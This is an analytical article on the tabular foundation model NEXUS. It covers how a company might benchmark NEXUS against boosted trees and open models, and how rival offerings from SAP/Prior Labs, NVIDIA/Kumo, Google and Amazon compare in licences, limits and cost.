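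A test of NEXUS should include at least two other models for comparison. One is a boosted-tree program such as LightGBM or CatBoost, properly tuned on earlier and later periods within the training data. The other is an open tabular model, and Kumo Tabular is convenient because NVIDIA released its weights under an open licence. The free licence for TabPFN-3.5 allows internal evaluation but forbids "competitive benchmarking for procurement decisions", so a company using it to choose a supplier would need a commercial agreement. If the table is very long or grouped, the test should also include RealMLP because of its results on BeyondArena.

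Fundamental promises to remove most of the manual data preparation, so the company testing NEXUS should run the comparison twice. To compare the models, it should give every method the same finished table. To compare the two ways of working, it should give NEXUS the raw records and have its own data scientists prepare columns for LightGBM as they normally would and record their hours. Fundamental's engineers shouldn't see the test outcomes in either comparison.

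The number of test customers has to match the size of the gain that the company hopes to find. If q is the share of customers that one method gets right and the other gets wrong, a gain of d is about two standard errors when the number of test customers is

n = 4q / d²

If q is 5% and d is half a percentage point, as in the earlier cost example, n is 8,000. The company would need a trial on about 16,000 customers to have a good chance of detecting the gain, and could not detect it with 500.

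Accuracy alone isn't enough, because the company will act on the probabilities. A model is calibrated if, among customers to whom it gives a 40% chance of leaving, about 40% do leave. Suppose a model puts 1,000 customers into two groups:

| Predicted chance of leaving | Customers | Share who left |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 800 | 6% |
| 40% | 200 | 30% |

The average error, weighted by group size, is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 10 = 2.8 percentage points. As in the earlier example, making an offer to a real leaver is worth $20 on average. If each offer costs $7, the model predicts a profit of 0.4 × 20 − 7 = $1 for each customer in the second group. The actual result is 0.3 × 20 − 7, a loss of $1. The model's AUC would not show this error, because it depends only on the order of the predictions, which is right here.

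Simple corrections can often repair such errors. In *Beyond IID*, adjusting the probabilities afterwards improved most of the methods, though not TabPFN-2.6 or RealMLP. The test should give every method the same opportunity for correction, using only the training data. *TabReliBench* (2026) also checks calibration within subgroups. A lender would need this check because a model can be right on average while overstating the risk for one group of applicants and understating it for another. For spending forecasts, *TabReliBench* scores the whole range of predicted amounts if the model provides one.

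The company should also record how long each method takes to fit, to predict a million customers in one batch, and to answer a single request. It should count the costs of the machine, the software fee and the staff hours, since boosted trees are cheap to run but may need more preparation. It can then use the break-even formula given earlier to check whether the gain in accuracy is worth the extra cost.

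The comparison with Kumo Tabular, the open model, matters most in this test. If NEXUS beats LightGBM but only ties with Kumo Tabular, the company has a good reason to use a pretrained model, but not to pay for NEXUS on the basis of accuracy.

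## Rival models and their owners since the launch

Several tabular foundation models already existed when NEXUS launched on 5 February 2026, and some were free for anyone to download, although VentureBeat's headline about the launch used the phrase "first major foundation model". By December, SAP, NVIDIA, Google and Amazon were all offering rivals to NEXUS, two of them after buying the companies that had developed the models.

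### What existed on launch day

Exactly a year before the launch, Fortune (2025) reported that the start-up Prior Labs had raised €9 million to develop TabPFN, a foundation model for tables. Hollmann and colleagues had described the model's second version, which could handle about 10,000 rows, in Nature a few weeks earlier. TabPFN-2.5 followed before the end of 2025. According to Prior Labs, its successor, TabPFN-2.6, has the same limits of 100,000 rows and 2,000 columns. DuckDB's documentation for *anofox tabfm*, a database add-on that runs these models, gives TabPFN-2.6 a limit of 50,000 rows, which is still about five times that of the version in Nature.

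Amazon released the first version of Mitra in 2025. According to the documentation for AutoGluon, Amazon's free prediction software, Mitra beat the second version of TabPFN, TabICL and CatBoost on public benchmarks when it was released, though it worked best on tables with fewer than 5,000 rows. Kumo introduced KumoRFM, its model for linked tables, the same year. A Kumo co-founder told Fortune at the time that customers only had to point the model at their data and define churn to get a prediction a second later.

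NEXUS was therefore not the first, and Fundamental's own researchers knew this, since their 2025 white paper praises TabICL.

The word "major" is easier to defend. Fundamental launched with far more money than Prior Labs' €9 million or Kumo's $37 million. The existing models did best on small datasets, so a company with very long tables could fairly have said that none of them was good enough for its purposes. But this makes NEXUS an important advance only if it predicts well from long tables, which Fundamental hasn't shown.

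### SAP buys Prior Labs

SAP sells the software in which many large companies keep their accounts, orders and staff records. It announced on 4 May 2026 that it would buy Prior Labs, according to Doolpa's *SAP to Acquire Prior Labs, Maker of TabPFN* (2026). It completed the purchase in July.

In its May press release, SAP said that the terms of its purchase of Prior Labs were undisclosed and that it would invest more than €1 billion in the company over the next four years. That averages more than €250 million a year, about as much as Fundamental has raised in total. Tech.eu (2026) reported that SAP had paid over €1 billion, which is probably a misunderstanding of the planned investment.

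In September, SAP (2026) began offering TabPFN-3.5 Plus through SAP AI Core, the service on which its customers run AI models. Suggested uses include forecasting cash flow and predicting late payments and unreliable suppliers. SAP can offer these predictions to existing customers, who already record much of the relevant data in its software. It also has its own tabular models, the SAP-RPT family, which it started before the purchase.

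SAP says that Prior Labs will stay independent and that it will support the start-up's open-source strategy. The Next Web's *SAP buys Prior Labs to anchor a European frontier AI lab* points out that large software companies have a mixed record of leaving acquired laboratories alone. Prior Labs' open-source terms allow commercial use of the TabPFN-2.6 code if the user credits the company, but they don't cover the weights, which have a separate non-commercial licence (reproduced in ScanCode LicenseDB). This restriction predates SAP's purchase, since TabPFN-2.5 had the same terms. For TabPFN-3, the DuckDB documentation lists testing, evaluation and internal benchmarking as the only permitted uses.

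The purchase is awkward for Fundamental, which has its own agreement with SAP. SAP can still work with both companies, but it now has less reason to recommend NEXUS.

### Kumo moves to NVIDIA

NVIDIA, which makes the GPUs that most of these models run on, bought Kumo at about the same time. On 3 June, Goldman (2026) reported in *Nvidia snaps up Kumo AI in latest acquisition* that Kumo's three founders had moved to NVIDIA in May. Two people familiar with the deal confirmed the purchase, but Goldman couldn't learn the price and NVIDIA declined to comment. Kumo's customers had included the delivery company DoorDash, the discussion site Reddit and the British supermarket chain Sainsbury's.

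Kumo used to sell its software, but NVIDIA now gives much of it away. UMass Amherst's announcement of a November talk by one of the founders, *From Tables to Predictions*, describes this as a change from a software business to an open-source initiative. NVIDIA had released Kumo Tabular, its single-table model, by 29 September, when *NVIDIA Kumo Tabular Sets a New Accuracy-Efficiency Frontier for Tabular Prediction* (Qu, 2026) presented it. Companies can use the weights commercially under the OpenMDW-1.1 licence. Qu and colleagues also published the training code and the generator of artificial tables, so another developer could train a similar model from scratch.

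Kumo Relational, the model for linked tables, comes as a container, a package that holds the model and all the software it needs. The telephone company would supply its customer, ticket and payment tables and state which columns connect them. According to NVIDIA's *Kumo Relational Foundation Model (NIM)*, version 1.0 was for research and evaluation only, while version 1.1 allows commercial use. But version 1.1 predicts only classes and numbers, while version 1.0 could also make forecasts and predict future links, such as which customer will buy which product. A company therefore can't use those extra functions commercially under the free licence.

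NVIDIA can afford to give the models away because they create demand for its GPUs. The Kumo Relational container runs only on supported NVIDIA hardware. In *NVIDIA Open Models Advance Europe's Sovereign Intelligence Across Industries*, Briski (2026) promotes the Kumo family among models that organizations can run on infrastructure they control. That control appeals to the same security-conscious customers as Fundamental's encrypted deployment.

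### Google's two sets of terms

Google released TabFM on 30 June. Anyone can download the weights, but Google Research forbids commercial or production use of them. A bank could test TabFM on its own computers for research but couldn't use that copy to approve loans.

For business use, Google offers the model inside BigQuery, its cloud service for storing and analysing large tables. Kong and Das say users can get predictions with a single SQL command, `AI.PREDICT`. An analyst who already works in BigQuery wouldn't need to move the table, set up a machine or write Python. Like SAP, Google offers predictions where its customers already keep their data.

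### Amazon as seller and competitor

Amazon sells NEXUS to its cloud customers and rents them the machine that runs it. It also publishes Mitra-v2, which does the same kind of work and is free to license. According to AutoGluon's source code, a team at AWS AI developed the first Mitra. AWS is also the part of Amazon that sells NEXUS.

Tao and colleagues released Mitra-v2's weights and code in September under Apache-2.0, an open-source licence that allows commercial use. Amazon promoted the model on its science blog on 10 November, five months after it added NEXUS to SageMaker. The AutoGluon documentation recommends the first Mitra to companies "concerned about data sharing and hosting", a concern Fundamental also tries to address.

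This probably matters less to Amazon than to Fundamental. Amazon earns money from the machine whether the customer runs NEXUS, Mitra-v2 or TabPFN-3.5-Plus, which SageMaker also offers, so it has reason to carry every popular model without particularly favoring one. But NEXUS brings in more computing revenue per customer than a small free model would, because it takes up a whole eight-GPU machine, so Amazon's sales staff may be happy to recommend it.

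Depending on Amazon is a risk for Fundamental. Amazon invoices the customers, so it knows who buys NEXUS, and it could improve Mitra or promote it more heavily if the market turns out to be large. Fundamental presumably understood this, since the first version of Mitra came out before the partnership. No public evidence suggests that Amazon has used its position against NEXUS. Fundamental can reduce the risk by selling directly and on other clouds, as it says it does, but most published detail about running NEXUS concerns Amazon's cloud.

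### What a customer can get

The table compares the models' terms for business use. "Not disclosed" means Fundamental doesn't appear to have published the information.

| Model and owner | Can customers download the weights? | Commercial use | Stated size limits | Tables | How customers get it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NEXUS, Fundamental | No | Paid subscription; software fee not disclosed | "Billion-row capability"; column and class limits not disclosed | AWS says it connects several, Kumo says one | AWS Marketplace or directly from Fundamental |
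| TabPFN-3.5, Prior Labs (SAP) | Yes for the standard version, no for Plus | By commercial agreement | Its predecessor, TabPFN-3, reached 1m rows with 200 columns in tests | One; separate software flattens linked tables | SAP AI Core, SageMaker or Prior Labs |
| Kumo Tabular, NVIDIA | Yes | Free | 200,000 training rows and 500 columns per run by default | One | Download |
| Kumo Relational 1.1, NVIDIA | Yes, inside the container | Allowed, subject to NVIDIA's terms for the container | None on the product page | Several | Download, for NVIDIA GPUs |
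| TabFM, Google | Yes | Only through BigQuery | Ten classes; works best with up to 500 columns | One | BigQuery |
| Mitra-v2, Amazon | Yes | Free | 32,768 labelled rows per prediction; wide tables cut to 256 columns | One | Download |

The class limits aren't strictly comparable. Google's *TabFM 1.0.0 (PyTorch)* calls TabFM's ten-class limit a hard limit of the design, whereas Kumo Tabular and Mitra-v2 split a task with more classes into smaller ones. A shop sorting products into 200 categories could therefore use either of those two but not the released version of TabFM.

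The biggest obstacle to comparing NEXUS with its rivals is the lack of a published software fee. A buyer would also want to know how many columns and classes the model accepts, whether it really works with linked tables, and how long Fundamental will keep old versions available. With Kumo Tabular or Mitra-v2, the customer can keep a copy of the weights and run the same version for years, even if the owner loses interest in the product.

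### The pressure on price and access

The first argument against Fundamental is cost. Qu and colleagues report that the larger versions of Kumo Tabular can handle 150 million cells on one H100 GPU, more than the 100 million in a table with 200,000 rows and 500 columns. NEXUS needs a machine with eight GPUs, which costs $53,140 a month before the software fee. At an eighth of that price, one GPU would cost about $6,600 a month, with no fee for the model. A company would still have to pay its own staff to install and maintain Kumo Tabular, but the saving of about $46,500 a month would cover much of that work.

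Free models are also easier to try. Machine Learning Times' *Tabular LLMs* (2026) reproduces an article whose author ran a free model with 28 million weights at home and confirmed that it beat tuned XGBoost. To test NEXUS, a potential customer has to either subscribe and start an expensive machine or arrange a trial with Fundamental.

Training a leading model doesn't take $255 million. Qu and colleagues list the computing time for every stage of Kumo Tabular's training. The largest version needed 11,617 GPU-hours for the classifier and 11,531 for the regressor. RunsOn's listed price for an eight-GPU Amazon machine works out at $7.91 per GPU-hour, so both runs together would cost about $183,000. Those GPUs are slightly newer than the ones NVIDIA used, and the estimate excludes salaries and earlier experiments. Even 50 times that amount would be under $10 million. Fundamental may need its money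 to train a much larger model or to sell to large companies, but its funding alone won't keep competitors out.

The large owners' other strength is their existing customers, but the evidence for this one is thinner. SAP and Google have made their models easy to reach, but neither has said how many companies use them. Download counts are a poor substitute, because one program can download the same weights many times and many people who download a model never use it. SAP gives 3 million downloads for TabPFN, while AutoGluon's download page, *Mitra-v2 Classifier*, shows only 1,385 in a month. The Mitra-v2 figure does suggest that a free licence and a famous owner don't guarantee much interest.

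Named customers are somewhat better evidence. Tech.eu says Prior Labs' technology helps the Japanese manufacturer Hitachi prevent train failures and improves financial forecasts at the bank TD. Kumo had the three customers that Goldman lists. Fundamental's seven-figure contracts may well be larger than any of these, but its customers are still unnamed.

### What Fundamental could still offer

Training data could be Fundamental's most valuable advantage. If the company has found a way to train on billions of real tables, it has something Google's researchers considered out of reach. SAP's experience with FlexTab is some evidence that real tables help, at least where the columns contain text.

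But the only evidence for this advantage is the company's vague description of its data. Models trained entirely on artificial tables rank at or near the top of the public benchmarks, so real data is evidently not essential.

The advantage may not grow with sales, either. Many software companies use customer data to improve their products, which makes it harder for newcomers to catch up. According to AInauten, Fundamental has promised not to train NEXUS on customer data, so signing up another bank doesn't make the model better at banking. SAP might have an easier route to business data. When SAP announced the purchase, Prior Labs' chief executive, Frank Hutter, listed SAP's "data environment" among the benefits, though SAP hasn't said that it will train models on its customers' records.

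Scale is more promising for Fundamental, since the free models are still weak on very long tables. AWS advertises a billion rows for NEXUS, 5,000 times as many as Kumo Tabular uses in one run. But for now Fundamental's rivals have better evidence, because they report how their models perform on long tables even when the results are poor.

The free models offer little support. Google says the downloadable TabFM is not an officially supported product. The published instructions for Mitra-v2 require a developer to install three packages and provide a suitable GPU. A hospital that relies on predictions every morning needs someone to call when they stop, and Fundamental can charge for that support.

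Synthefy, a start-up that raised $6.5 million in August, gives away a tabular model called Nori. *Synthefy raises $6.5M for its number-crunching models* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that the company plans to earn money from private deployment, security controls, support and managed access. Investors evidently believe that customers will pay for these services. Any consulting firm that knows how to run Kumo Tabular could also offer them on top of a free model. Fundamental would have to provide better service, or a better model, to justify charging for both its model and its services.

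The encryption mostly protects Fundamental, which weakens secure deployment as an argument for NEXUS. A customer's records are at least as safe with a free model running on the customer's own computers without an internet connection. Encrypted deployment does make NEXUS more attractive than a service that requires companies to send their data to the supplier.

Fundamental's independence might also help it. A company that uses Oracle's business software may hesitate to buy forecasts from SAP, and one that uses several clouds may not want a model that Google offers commercially only in BigQuery. This is a guess about what customers want, and the argument is weaker for NVIDIA, which lets anyone run Kumo Tabular on any cloud with suitable GPUs.

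The two acquisitions also suggest that Fundamental's investors could make money even if NEXUS doesn't win the market, because large companies want teams that can build such models. Neither SAP nor NVIDIA has disclosed what it paid, so the deals don't show whether a buyer would pay the $1.4 billion at which investors valued Fundamental.
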